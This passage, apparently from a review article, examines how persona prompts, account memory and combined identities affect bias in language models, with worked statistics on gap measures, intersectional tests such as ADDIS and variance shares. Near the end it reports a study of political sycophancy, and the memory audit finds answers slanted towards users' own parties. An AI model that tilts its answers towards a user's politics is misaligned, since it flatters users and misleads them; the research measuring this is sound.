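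Feng and colleagues assigned personas to GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-3.1-8B. The personas came from HEXACO, a personality framework with six traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. Prompts told the model to act as someone with a high or a low level of one trait, which gave 12 personas. The agreeable persona, for example, forgives wrongs, judges others leniently and controls its temper. The researchers compared these personas with a default with no persona. On a personality questionnaire, the models generally described themselves in line with their assigned personas.

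**Multiple-choice questions.** The first test of bias used BBQ questions that lack the information needed for an answer, so that "unknown" is always correct. The score was

Bias = 100 × (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped share of errors − 1)

On these questions, the formula reduces to the percentage of answers that follow the stereotype minus the percentage that go against it. If a model gives 21 stereotyped answers to 30 questions and answers "unknown" to the other nine, its score is 70.

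By default, GPT-4o mini scored zero on gender, race and sexual orientation, but 70 on physical appearance and 46.7 on socioeconomic status. None of the 12 personas systematically lowered the high scores, and several raised them. The worst was the low honesty-humility persona in Llama, which raised the scores for physical appearance and socioeconomic status to 100, meaning that every answer followed the stereotype. The category scores quoted in the paper are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 questions per category. If so, a single answer could change a score by more than 3 points, and small changes mean little.

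**Open text.** For the second test, the models continued sentences about people and ideas from BOLD, a set of prompts grouped by gender, race, political ideology and religion. A program that rates words as positive or negative scored the tone of each continuation from −1 to 1. Feng and colleagues then calculated the average gap between groups:

Gap = [2 / (K(K − 1))] × Σ |μᵢ − μⱼ|

Here K is the number of groups, μᵢ is the mean tone for group i, and the sum covers every pair of groups once. A persona's effect is the gap with the persona minus the gap without it.

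A persona can make the tone kinder towards every group without reducing this gap:

| Invented data | Group A | Group B | Group C | Mean tone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Persona lifts all groups equally | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Persona lifts Group C most | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

In the default row, the differences between pairs are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.20, averaging 0.20. Adding 0.30 to every group's score leaves those differences unchanged. In the last row, every group gets a kinder description than in the default row, but the average difference is 50% larger.

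The agreeable persona tended to make the models' tone more positive, but its effect on the gaps was mixed. Each table cell gives the actual gap by default and then with the agreeable persona.

| Model | Gender | Race | Political ideology | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.170 → 0.073 | 0.152 → 0.037 | 0.178 → 0.142 | 0.076 → 0.096 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.189 → 0.133 | 0.066 → 0.089 | 0.148 → 0.184 | 0.159 → 0.122 |
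| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.064 → 0.023 | 0.119 → 0.054 | 0.173 → 0.215 | 0.114 → 0.149 |

Seven gaps fell and five rose. Feng and colleagues single out only one of these changes as reliable, the fall in GPT-4o mini's racial gap. They calculated 144 changes across all the personas, models and domains, and only a small minority were distinguishable from zero.

They conclude that personas leave the gaps largely unmoved, but the data are too noisy to establish that. Most groups had only about 50 continuations. GPT-4o mini's default gender gap of 0.170 has a 95% interval from 0.041 to 0.300, so even the apparent fall to 0.073 could be chance, and the test could also have missed a real improvement. Because the formula averages absolute differences, random variation also produces a positive gap where no true difference exists. A second scorer, a language model, agreed with the first on the direction of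 76% of the changes in tone, but only 54% of the changes in the gap. There is therefore good evidence that personas change tone, but only weak evidence about their effect on most gaps.

**Word association.** In the third test, the models assigned each word in a list of positive and negative attributes to one of two social groups. A score of 1 means every assignment followed the stereotype, and 0 means no overall association. The average scores by default were 0.98 for GPT-4o mini, 1.00 for DeepSeek and 0.93 for Llama. Most persona prompts didn't change the scores, and the largest single shift was −0.43.

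Feng and colleagues interpret this as a deeper layer of association that personas hardly reach. However, all three tests measure only outputs, not the models' internals. The word test is also insensitive because the models had to choose one of the two groups and always gave their most likely answer. A persona could therefore weaken an association from 99% to 60% without changing the score.

### Different side effects in different models

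*The Illusion of Debiasing* shows that the same persona can have different effects in different models. When the prompt described a disagreeable character who holds grudges and angers easily, the gender gap in Llama's open text rose from 0.064 to 0.363. The gap fell slightly in GPT-4o mini, from 0.170 to 0.131, and barely changed in DeepSeek, from 0.189 to 0.195. The interaction between persona and model is the difference between the changes in Llama and GPT-4o mini, (0.363 − 0.064) − (0.131 − 0.170), or about 0.34.

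Giving GPT-4o mini a persona high in honesty-humility reduced its racial gap from 0.152 to 0.050 but increased its religious gap from 0.076 to 0.158. A developer who tested only for race would have missed the increase. In DeepSeek, the racial gap rose and the religious gap fell, but both changes were small enough to be noise.

Persona prompts about one personality trait also changed the models' questionnaire scores on the other five. For each trait, Feng and colleagues compared the size of these changes with how the traits vary together among 25,914 people. An error of zero would mean that a model's other traits moved exactly as the human pattern predicts. With prompts for high levels of a trait, the average error was 0.37 in DeepSeek, 0.69 in GPT-4o mini and 0.87 in Llama. The prompt for high conscientiousness did not noticeably raise Llama's conscientiousness.

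These results conflict less with Shuo Wang and colleagues' than the title *The Illusion of Debiasing* suggests. Both teams found that agreeable personas can make text more positive, and Feng and colleagues add that a more positive tone doesn't show that the gap between groups is smaller. Feng and colleagues did not test the claim about toxicity, because their models produced almost no toxic text. The teams disagree more clearly on BBQ, where one found improvement and the other did not. Feng and colleagues used short descriptions of single traits, and they acknowledge that longer personas or further training might have more effect. For now, a developer can't assume that an agreeable persona will make a model fairer, and would have to test each persona on the specific model and for several kinds of bias.

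### Account memory as an unstated persona

Most of these experiments used invented personas. In ordinary use, a chatbot may have a lot of information about the user from previous conversations, even if the current prompt contains none. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, examined ChatGPT's memory with three constructed personas, two political and one neutral. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton University audit by the Algorithms+Elections Project, used real people's accounts instead.

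The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all of which had competitive Senate races. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, just before the midterm elections, a browser extension sent political questions through the participants' own accounts. The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and advice on how to vote. ChatGPT answered every question four times for each participant, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. The participants told the researchers about their politics, but the researchers did not pass this on to ChatGPT.

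Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They saw the four answers together, in random order and without labels for the memory setting. The repeated answers matter because ChatGPT rarely gives the same reply twice. If two answers without memory typically differ by 0.5 points, and an answer with memory differs from one without by 0.6, only the extra 0.1 can be an effect of memory.

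The measured effect was about that size. Answers with and without memory differed by 0.12 standard deviations (roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale) more than two answers without memory did. Memory could have produced this result just by making the answers more erratic, so the direction of the change is more informative. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party.

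The slant was rarely explicit. The judges found that only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright, both with memory on. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources, so they attribute the slant mainly to what the answers emphasized. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, a note for the journalism site Nieman Lab, Tameez (2026) quotes the audit's finding that answers with memory were only 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

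Some individual changes were much larger than the average of 0.1 points. For a Democrat in Michigan whose main concern was protecting democracy, the rating went from 0 without memory to −3 with it, and the answer with memory recommended the Democratic candidate. For a Republican in Ohio whose main concern was the price of prescription drugs, the rating went from −1.5 without memory to 0 with it. A shift towards the user's party can therefore make an answer more balanced, as in the second case, where the rating moved to the middle of the scale.

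The Algorithms+Elections Project describes these numbers as preliminary. They cover one product over four days in five states, the participants were people willing to install an extension, and AI judges did the rating. Turning memory off doesn't completely remove the persona, because ChatGPT can often still see the user's name and approximate location, so the comparison may understate the total effect of knowing who is asking. It also can't isolate which part of an account's history mattered, because that history combines the user's party, job, interests and writing style.

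## Personas with several identities: addition or interaction

Most personas in these experiments differed in a single attribute, but real people have a race, a gender, an age and a religion at once. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw argued that looking at racism and sexism separately misses much of the discrimination that Black women face. She described their experience as "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". Researchers now call bias against a combination of identities intersectional bias, although they don't all require it to exceed the sum of the separate biases.

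To test Crenshaw's claim on a language model, an auditor would measure how the model's answers change for Black people, for women and for Black women. The claim holds only if the change for Black women is larger than the sum of the other two. Removing the bias attached to each identity also removes the bias against the combination if the biases add, but can leave some of it if they interact.

### Simulating people with more than one identity

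An early experiment found the opposite of compounding. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) told the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to adopt a persona, then gave it 24 sets of questions on subjects such as physics, law and programming, where the persona should not have affected the answers. Playing a religious person or a physically disabled person cut the model's accuracy by more than 35% compared with playing "a human". Many of the errors were refusals, including replies that a physically disabled person could not do mathematics.

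The researchers then combined personas. A persona that was both religious and physically disabled scored higher than either persona alone, although it would have lost more than 70% if the losses added up. Other combinations of two low-scoring personas also scored higher than either persona alone. Combining a low-scoring persona with a high-scoring one gave an accuracy in between, which is also an interaction. A physically disabled man scored higher than a physically disabled person, although addition would predict about the same score for both, since playing "a man" made no significant difference by itself.

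Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that when only one of the two personas would make the model fail a question, the other persona counteracts it. They did not test this explanation, and they tried only 13 combinations on one model. Personas had much less effect on GPT-4-Turbo, which they tested only with single personas.

Later work suggests that models often ignore one of the identities. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) compared simulated answers from eight models with those of real Americans in 15 Pew Research Center surveys. For each question, the models estimated what share of people with one, two or three attributes, such as Black Republicans, would choose each option.

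Among real people, the effects of two identities were close to additive. For each pair, the test compared the group's difference from the general population with the sum of the two separate differences and with whichever one of them fit better alone. The sum fit better in 44.4% of comparisons. Because the test favors the single identity in this way and the surveys contain sampling noise, even perfectly additive groups would have reached only 49.3%. For GPT-4o-mini, the sum fit better in 9.3% of comparisons, while perfect addition would have given 29.7%.

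The errors also suggest that the models ignore one of the identities. If a model added identities, its errors about Black Republicans would be the sum of its errors about Black people and its errors about Republicans. But in 75% to 81% of cases, depending on the model, the errors for one identity matched those for the combination better than the sum did. The figure for GPT-4o-mini was 78%, compared with about 40% expected from a model that added identities and about 84% from one that used a single identity. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did no better than older models. Telling GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 to integrate both identities, or to reason step by step, did not help.

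When a persona combined identities, the models kept the effect of gender more often than its influence on real opinions warranted, and the effects of race and religion less often. But making the models add the effects of each identity would not be enough to make the simulations accurate. About 24% of GPT-4o-mini's simulated respondents would have to change their answers to match real groups with two identities. That share was 25% when the model's own estimates for single identities were added together, because those estimates were already wrong, and 6% when the real results for single identities were used instead.

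Ignoring an identity can't explain the result in *Bias Runs Deep*, because it would leave a combined persona close to one of its parts rather than above both. The two studies also used very different tasks. In both, combining identities had less effect than addition predicts.

### Why a common rule mistakes addition for interaction

Many audits use a simpler standard and call a bias intersectional when a group fares worse than each of its identities alone. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, show that the separate effects of each identity can satisfy this single-attribute rule just by adding up, without any interaction between them.

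In their example, a model rates personas for anxiety and depression. A Hindu woman scores 3 points higher on anxiety than a Hindu man, and a Muslim man scores 4 points higher on depression. If the effects add, a Muslim woman scores 3 points higher on anxiety and 4 points higher on depression. The two scales are at right angles, so her distance from the Hindu man is √(3² + 4²) = 5. This is greater than the distance for either identity alone, so the rule flags Muslim women even though the identities don't interact.

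The same thing happens with most pairs of biases. Let the vectors u and v be the changes for the two identities, with u at least as long as v. Under addition the combined change is u + v, and the rule flags it when it is longer than u. Squaring both lengths gives

‖u + v‖² − ‖u‖² = ‖v‖² + 2‖u‖‖v‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the changes. If u and v are equally long, the right-hand side is positive whenever θ is less than 120°. The rule therefore flags two equal biases that only add, unless they point in largely opposite directions.

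The rule can also miss real interactions. Suppose the Muslim woman's scores differ from the sum by 1.5 points. If the difference is in the same direction as the sum, her distance from the Hindu man grows from 5 to 6.5. If it is at right angles to the sum, the distance grows only to about 5.2. And if being Muslim lowered anxiety by 4 points instead of raising depression, the two effects would nearly cancel, leaving a sum of −1. An interaction of −1.5 would bring the total to −2.5, which is still smaller in size than the effect of being Muslim alone, so the rule would not flag it.

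A significance test can show that identity affects a model's outputs without showing that two identities interact. One common method shuffles the identity labels among the personas many times and checks whether the real result is larger than the shuffled ones. Shuffling removes every effect of identity, including the separate effect of each one, so a result can pass this test even if the effects simply add together.

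### Measuring the distance from the sum

Rahul and colleagues propose a test called the Additive Intersectional Screen, or ADDIS, which compares each group with the sum of its separate effects. They designed it for personas with six attributes, which a model rates on a series of questionnaires. The first step is to fit an equation without interactions:

predicted answers = c + β(gender) + β(age) + β(orientation) + β(class) + β(religion) + β(caste)

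Here c is a constant, and each β is the estimated effect of one value of an attribute, such as "Muslim" for religion. Each persona has a list of scores, so each β is a list too. The equation includes all six attributes even when the test concerns only two. Otherwise, if the Muslim women in the sample were poorer than average, the effect of poverty could look like an interaction between religion and gender.

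A persona's residual is the difference between its actual and predicted answers. ADDIS averages the residuals of everyone in a group and takes the length of the result:

δ = ‖average of (actual answers − predicted answers)‖

This is the additive residual distance. In the example, it is 0 when the effects add and 1.5 when the interaction is 1.5 points in either direction.

Random variation also makes δ larger than zero. To find out how large it gets by chance, ADDIS uses a procedure known as the Freedman–Lane method:

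1. Create an artificial dataset with no interactions. Keep each persona's predicted answers, randomly choose whether to flip the sign of its residuals, and add the two together. The separate effects stay in place. A real interaction pushes a group's residuals in the same direction, so the random flips cancel it out.
2. Recalculate δ for every group, and repeat the process for 2,000 artificial datasets.
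3. Compare each group's real δ with its average in the artificial data, measured in standard deviations. Small groups vary more by chance, so their raw distances aren't comparable with those of large groups.
4. Find the largest of these standardized distances in each artificial dataset. Flag a real group only if its value is higher than 95% of those maximums.

With several hundred groups, some will look unusual by chance, so the last step is meant to keep the probability of even one false flag at 5%.

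### Tests on data with known interactions

Nobody knows which interactions a real model has, so Rahul and colleagues built datasets whose interactions they knew. They started with real answers from three models, kept the separate effects of each attribute and removed the interactions. Any of the 738 groups in each dataset that a test flagged was therefore a false positive. They then added interactions of known size to see how many each test would find.

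| Test | False flags per dataset | Datasets with any false flag | Added interactions found | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-attribute rule with shuffled labels | 66.1 | 100% | 48% | 6% |
| Single-attribute rule with Freedman–Lane | 0.03 | 2.7% | 32% | 99% |
| ADDIS | 0.09 | 8.7% | 84% | 99% |

Replacing the shuffled labels with the Freedman–Lane method almost eliminated the rule's false flags, but the rule still missed two-thirds of the interactions. The direction of the interaction relative to the sum explains much of this. Among interactions of 0.8 standard deviations, the corrected rule found 93% of those pointing in the same direction as the sum, but 35% of those at right angles to it. ADDIS found 90% and 97%, respectively.

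The researchers acknowledge that the comparison of 84% with 32% favours ADDIS, because they copied the added interactions from groups that ADDIS had flagged in real data. With randomly chosen groups and answers rounded to whole numbers, ADDIS found 78% of interactions of two standard deviations and the corrected rule found 69%. At one standard deviation, the figures were 30% and 5%.

An ordinary regression that tests each score separately also did well on unrounded questionnaire scores. It found 76% of the interactions and gave a false positive in 9.3% of datasets when its standard errors allowed for uneven noise. So the case for comparing groups with a sum is stronger than the case for using ADDIS in particular.

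Rounding is a problem for all these methods because models answer most questionnaires in whole numbers. Suppose a persona has an underlying score of 2.2 on a questionnaire item, and two identities each add 0.2. With either identity alone, the score is 2.4, which rounds to 2. With both, it is 2.6, which rounds to 3. The recorded answers show an interaction even though the underlying effects are additive, which is another case of the scale dependence described earlier.

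ADDIS flagged at least one group in 20% of the rounded datasets with no added interactions, not counting groups where rounding alone had created a large interaction. The figure is 40% if every flag counts as false, as the preregistered plan specified. The published alternatives did worse, with false flags in 73% to 100% of datasets. A single flagged group in a questionnaire audit is therefore weak evidence of an interaction until another method confirms it.

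### An audit of 10,000 Indian personas

Rahul and colleagues then applied ADDIS to 13 open models with up to 24 billion parameters, and to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They wrote descriptions of 10,000 fictional Indians in everyday scenes. One describes a young woman waiting for a ferry, who is lower middle class, lesbian, Hindu and a member of the Kamma caste. The models read each description and rated the person on 82 questionnaire items about personality, empathy, anxiety and depression. In the previous section's terms, the models judge these personas rather than play them.

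The researchers assigned most attributes independently so that rare combinations would appear often enough to study. This makes interactions easier to estimate, but the personas don't represent India's population. Independent assignment also produced some contradictory personas, such as a man described as a lesbian. A flag for such a group may reflect the model's reaction to the contradiction.

On average, ADDIS flagged 22 of the 738 groups in the open models (3.0%) when it used nine summary scores, such as extraversion and anxiety, and 7.5% when it used the individual items. On the summary scores, the single-attribute rule with shuffled labels flagged 52 groups per model, and ADDIS flagged about nine of those.

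Gender identity combined with sexual orientation produced the strongest interactions on the summary scores in every model. The 12 groups defined by this combination were less than 2% of those tested but received about a third of the flags. ADDIS flagged queer transgender people and heterosexual transgender people in all 13 open models, and queer men in 12. These findings partly depend on one another, because a strong interaction in one group also shifts the predictions for related groups. Once the researchers accounted for queer transgender people separately, the interaction for queer men remained significant in only four models.

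The interactions were small in practical terms. On an anxiety scale from 0 to 21, a typical model scored queer transgender people 0.28 points lower than expected from adding the two labels' separate effects. This may be because "queer" can refer to gender identity as well as sexual orientation, so it adds less information about someone already described as transgender, but the study did not test this explanation.

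The 3.0% figure does not necessarily contradict Rennard and Xypolopoulos, who found that models rarely combine two identities additively, because a group without a flag may still have an interaction. In tests with known interactions in randomly chosen groups, ADDIS detected only about half of those that measured half a standard deviation on the summary scores.

The designs also differ. Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared prompts with one identity to prompts with two, so they could detect whether adding an identity displaced another. The Indian personas all had six identities. If each extra identity weakens the others by a similar amount, the separate effects in the ADDIS equation already include that loss and could still appear additive.

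When Rahul and colleagues repeated the audit on 5,000 new personas with five of the models, only about half of the flagged groups were significant again. The main interactions replicated much more consistently. Both transgender groups were flagged again in all five models, and queer men in four or five, depending on whether the test used summary scores or individual items.

The direction of the effects was less stable. With the original prompts, seven of the 12 models in a rewording experiment attributed less anxiety to queer transgender people than adding the effects of the two identities would predict. Five did so with one rewording and only one with the other, though interactions between gender identity and orientation still appeared in most of the models. An audit that uses only one wording could therefore report that two identities offset each other when another wording would show no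 such effect.

ADDIS also tests only pairs of identities. A large interaction among three identities can show up in the pairs within that trio, so the effect in a flagged pair may depend on a third identity. The questionnaires measure what a model attributes to a person, not whether that attribution causes harm. Attributing less anxiety to someone might be a kinder stereotype, or it might lead a medical assistant to overlook a problem. An auditor would have to test the medical decision to find out.

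### Caste and class

The main audit was poorly suited to detecting interactions between caste and class. It used 31 caste and community labels and six classes, so each combination had only about 54 personas on average. ADDIS skipped the 47 combinations with fewer than 50 personas, and the others were too small to measure well. No group involving caste was significant in more than four of the 13 open models on the summary scores, but this is weak evidence that the effects add rather than interact.

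Rahul and colleagues therefore used counterfactual quartets, which are four versions of the same persona that differ only in two labels. For caste and class, the versions were:

- a rich Brahmin, from the top of the traditional caste hierarchy;
- a rich Dalit, from the castes once treated as "untouchable";
- a poor working-class Brahmin;
- a poor working-class Dalit.

The interaction is the effect of changing caste in the poor versions of the description minus its effect in the rich versions, with everything else kept the same.

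The reference for a small interaction is a change from adult to senior citizen combined with a change from middle class to upper middle class. The table gives the overall size of each interaction, as the median over the 13 open models.

| Labels changed | Median size | Open models where it exceeded the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Man to transgender person; heterosexual to queer | 2.36 | 13 of 13 |
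| Brahmin to Dalit; rich to poor working class | 2.10 | 12 of 13 |
| Man to woman; heterosexual to queer | 0.68 | 5 of 13 |
| Adult to senior citizen; middle to upper middle class (reference) | 0.47 | – |

The interaction between caste and class was almost as large as the one between transgender identity and queer orientation. The reference is easy to exceed because it involves small changes in age and class, while the caste comparison goes from one extreme to the other. The results for individual traits are stronger evidence, since nine models rated poor working-class Dalits significantly more conscientious than addition predicted and none rated them significantly less conscientious than predicted.

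Eight models also attributed significantly less extraversion to poor working-class Dalits than adding the effects of caste and class would predict, and eight attributed significantly less neuroticism. For anxiety and depression, the direction of the difference varied between models. Three models gave this group significantly higher depression scores than predicted, and six gave it significantly lower ones. Caste and class therefore interact in most of the models, but they do not generally compound each other.

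The transgender result also depends on the specific identity. Replacing "transgender person" with "woman" reduced the interaction by more than two-thirds. An auditor who tested gender only by comparing men with women would have missed most of the interaction.

### Audits that report compounding disadvantage

Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about combined identities in *Compounding Disadvantage*. They asked four models to explain science and mathematics problems to students whose profiles combined attributes such as caste or race, income, disability and type of college. The explanations for the most privileged and most marginalized profiles differed by up to 2.55 school grade levels, as estimated by readability formulas.

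They use the single-attribute rule, concluding that the disadvantages compound non-additively because the combined gap is larger than any single attribute predicts. Rahul and colleagues tested a version of the rule that compares each group with the most privileged one. On their artificial data, it raised false flags in every dataset, and only about 1% of its flags were correct. The team did not reanalyse the student data, so those effects may still interact, but the size of the gap doesn't show that they do.

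The other evidence for compounding has similar problems. As Gupta, Patil and colleagues added attributes to the profiles, the variance in grade level rose from 3.77 to 5.31, but adding independent effects would also increase the variance. The researchers also used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the attributes that contributed to it, and found that disability became more important in the fuller profiles. Ranking attributes this way doesn't compare their combined effect with the sum of their separate effects.

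Some of their figures do allow a rough comparison with addition. High-income students at one of the elite Indian Institutes of Technology received explanations 1.15 grade levels higher than low-income students at state colleges. For GPT-4o-mini, on problems from India's engineering entrance examination, income alone made a difference of 0.43, and the reported effect of college type converts to about 0.35. If these two effects simply added, the gap would be about 0.8.

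The extra 0.35 could be an interaction, but the audit used only 100 profiles per country, so each of these two groups has about ten. If one group happened to include more disabled students, that could explain much of the difference.

The figures on caste and disability are closer to a proper test of addition, which predicts the same disability penalty in every caste category. The penalty was 1.06 grade levels for students from Scheduled Tribes, 0.74 for the General category, 0.68 for Other Backward Classes and 0.54 for Scheduled Castes. The larger penalty for Scheduled Tribes than for the General category fits the idea that disadvantages compound, but the penalties for Other Backward Classes and Scheduled Castes were smaller than the General category's. With 20 to 29 profiles in each category, chance could explain differences in either direction.

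Several of the study's main claims don't depend on an interaction. The 2.55-level gap is just as large if the effects of each attribute add up, and a student with several disadvantages still receives much simpler explanations than a test of any one attribute would suggest. Low-income and disabled students received simpler explanations even at elite colleges. Additive effects would produce this result too, because a benefit from attending an elite college would not cancel a separate penalty for low income. The claim that the combined disadvantage exceeds the sum of the separate ones lacks support.

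Gupta, Patil and colleagues show that models judged students by their identities without any information about their ability. That is a problem whether the effects of those identities add or interact. The researchers don't claim to know which level of explanation is best, and a simpler one isn't necessarily worse for a student.

Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *ABLEIST*, also report compounding harm in 2,820 simulated hiring conversations from six models. The harms increased when they added marginalized gender and caste identities to disabled candidates. Rahul and colleagues also tested this kind of stepwise comparison, flagging a group whenever a second identity moved the answers further than the first had alone. This method falsely flagged groups in every artificial dataset. Harm would increase with each added identity under either addition or amplification, so the comparison can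 identify the candidates that models treat worst but can't show whether their identities interact.

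## How much the model, the persona and the prompt each contribute

A developer with time for only a few tests has to choose whether to vary the model, the persona or the prompt first. To compare these factors, many studies report each one's variance share, the fraction of all the variation in the outputs that it accounts for. The shares differ widely between studies. An assigned persona accounts for 92% of the variation in one study below and about 1% in another, mostly because the researchers tested different things.

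### Dividing up the variation

The calculation starts with the total sum of squares, SS_total. This is the distance of every result from the overall average, squared and added up. A factor's own sum of squares is what that total would be if every result equalled the average for its setting of the factor. Dividing one by the other gives the variance share, which statisticians call eta squared:

η² = SS_factor / SS_total

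Schwager and colleagues calculated the same kind of share, an R² based on distances between answer distributions, for each part of a prompt.

In the invented example from the first section, Model A's gap between two groups of applicants was 2 points at baseline, 4 with the new wording, 5 with the persona and 12 with both. These four gaps average 5.75.

- **Total:** (2 − 5.75)² + (4 − 5.75)² + (5 − 5.75)² + (12 − 5.75)² = 56.75.
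- **Wording:** the gap averages 3.5 without the new wording and 8 with it. Both are 2.25 from the overall average, and there are four results, so the sum is 4 × 2.25² = 20.25.
- **Persona:** the averages are 3 and 8.5, so the sum is 4 × 2.75² = 30.25.
- **Interaction:** the remainder is 56.75 − 20.25 − 30.25 = 6.25.

The same steps give the shares for Model B, and for all eight results together.

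| Source of variation | Model A alone | Model B alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 53% | 20% | 29% |
| Wording | 36% | 0% | 14% |
| Wording with persona | 11% | 80% | 0.2% |
| Model | – | – | 14% |
| Interactions that involve the model | – | – | 42% |

The interaction between wording and persona accounts for 80% of the variation in Model B and only 11% in Model A, but the effect itself is larger in Model A (+5 points against −4). Model B's results hardly vary, with a total sum of squares of only 5, so a smaller effect makes up a larger share. In the last column the two models' interactions nearly cancel, as before, and the difference between them appears in the bottom row. An analyst who estimated only the three main effects would leave 42% of the variation unexplained, and a reader might mistake that for randomness, although the example contains none.

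Some papers report partial eta squared, which leaves the other factors out of the denominator:

partial η² = SS_factor / (SS_factor + SS_residual)

When every interaction is estimated, the residual is the variation between repeated runs of the same combination. Suppose the auditor runs each of Model A's four combinations twice, and for each combination one run is a point above the figure given earlier and the other is a point below. The persona's ordinary share is then 50%, but its partial share is 88%. The partial shares for the wording and the interaction are 84% and 61%, so the three partial shares add up to 233%. *StylisticBias* (2026), a study of how models judge faces, reports partial values of 0.248 for the trait being judged and 0.153 for the visual feature that changed. Those values do not mean that the two factors account for 25% and 15% of all the variation.

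### Three studies with different answers

The largest share of variation attributed to personas comes from *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told seven models to play people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, and added a default condition with no persona. They described each persona in three equivalent prompts and ran each combination 50 times. The models wrote about a typical workday and filled in an ADHD questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. Three judge models that had not seen the persona instructions rated the workday accounts on the same scale. The persona accounted for about 90% of the variation in both the questionnaire scores and the judges' ratings, and the choice of model for less than 3%.

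In the same month, all five of those researchers and two colleagues published *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026), in which the choice of model mattered most. They asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, using ten prompts and running each combination of model and prompt 100 times. A scoring program rated the originality of the ideas.

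| Outcome | Persona | Prompt | Model | Interaction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD questionnaire (Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues) | 92.3% | 0.5% | 0.3% | not estimated | 6.8% |
| ADHD ratings by judges (same study) | 89.5% | 0.6% | 2.6% | not estimated | 7.2% |
| Originality (Haase and colleagues) | counted under prompt | 36.4% | 40.9% | 12.1% | 10.6% |
| Number of ideas (same study) | counted under prompt | 4.2% | 51.3% | 10.8% | 33.7% |

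In *R.U.Psycho?*, Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) found that personas had almost no effect. Three models answered a questionnaire about gender and sex diversity while playing people of different genders and ethnic groups. The only significant effect of persona was that GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B scored slightly higher on one of the five scales when they played White people or men. Differences between models were much larger. Qwen 2.5 72B gave more conservative answers than the other two on three scales. Schelb and colleagues did not calculate variance shares, so their results are only roughly comparable with the figures in the table.

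### Why the shares differ

A factor's share depends on how far apart its tested settings are. The personas in *Stable Personas* run from almost no symptoms to severe ones, and the persona text describes the very trait that the questionnaire measures. A model that simply follows the instruction will produce a large persona share. The published means and standard deviations show how much the choice of personas matters:

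| Personas compared, in equal numbers | Mean questionnaire scores | Persona's share |
|---|---|---|
| Low and high | 1.2 and 29.0 | 98% |
| Moderate and high | 18.5 and 29.0 | 71% |
| Default and moderate | 14.7 and 18.5 | 17% |

If the researchers had used the same models and questionnaire but tested only whether a moderate persona changes the default answers, they would have found that the persona explains about a sixth of the variation.

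Schelb and colleagues' personas were at the other extreme, identifying a person only by a surname and "Mr." or "Ms." They caution that the lack of an ethnicity effect may not hold for more detailed personas. Similarly, in Weeber and colleagues' experiments with user personas, a name in the system prompt produced far fewer differences than an explicit statement of the user's identity. The small persona effect in *R.U.Psycho?* is therefore weak evidence that models ignore their assigned personas, because the prompts may have given them little information to use.

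The studies also vary the prompt in very different ways. *Stable Personas* compares three versions of one description. The prompts in the creative task include advice to think across domains, a warning to avoid generic ideas, and a persona described as the most creative person on the planet. Those three raised originality, while four minor changes (a paraphrase, a formatting rule, a new order and some typos) scored about the same as the baseline. The 36% share therefore comes mainly from prompts that ask for something different, so it doesn't conflict with the share of under 1% for equivalent prompts.

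Sometimes the prompt has the largest effect because it specifies what the model should answer. Soleimani (2026), in *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline*, had models invent recessions for testing investment portfolios. The choice among 30 prompt variants affected the results more than any other factor. But the prompts specified how severe the recession should be, and when Soleimani removed those instructions, GPT-5.6-luna produced recessions 1.6 percentage points milder.

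How much each factor contributes depends as much on the outcome measured as on the settings compared. The creative prompts explained only 4% of the variation in the number of ideas, which is unsurprising because none of them asked for more ideas. The models ranged from about 14 ideas per reply for Gemini 3 Pro to more than 150 for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A prompt that asked for exactly 20 ideas would presumably have removed most of that difference.

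How much a persona contributes can depend on the outcome measured. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) had five models comment on policy news. They varied the political persona assigned to the model, the user's political identity and the opinion the user expressed. Judge models scored each reply from −10 (left) to +10 (right). The assigned persona explained 11% to 25% of the variation in these scores, but only 0.1% to 1.3% of the variation in how far the user's identity and opinion shifted them. Giving a model a centrist persona might therefore change its starting position without making it less likely to drift towards the user's views.

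### Interactions in the residual

The equation in *Stable Personas* has terms for the persona, the model and the prompt, but none for their interactions:

score = average + persona + model + prompt + residual

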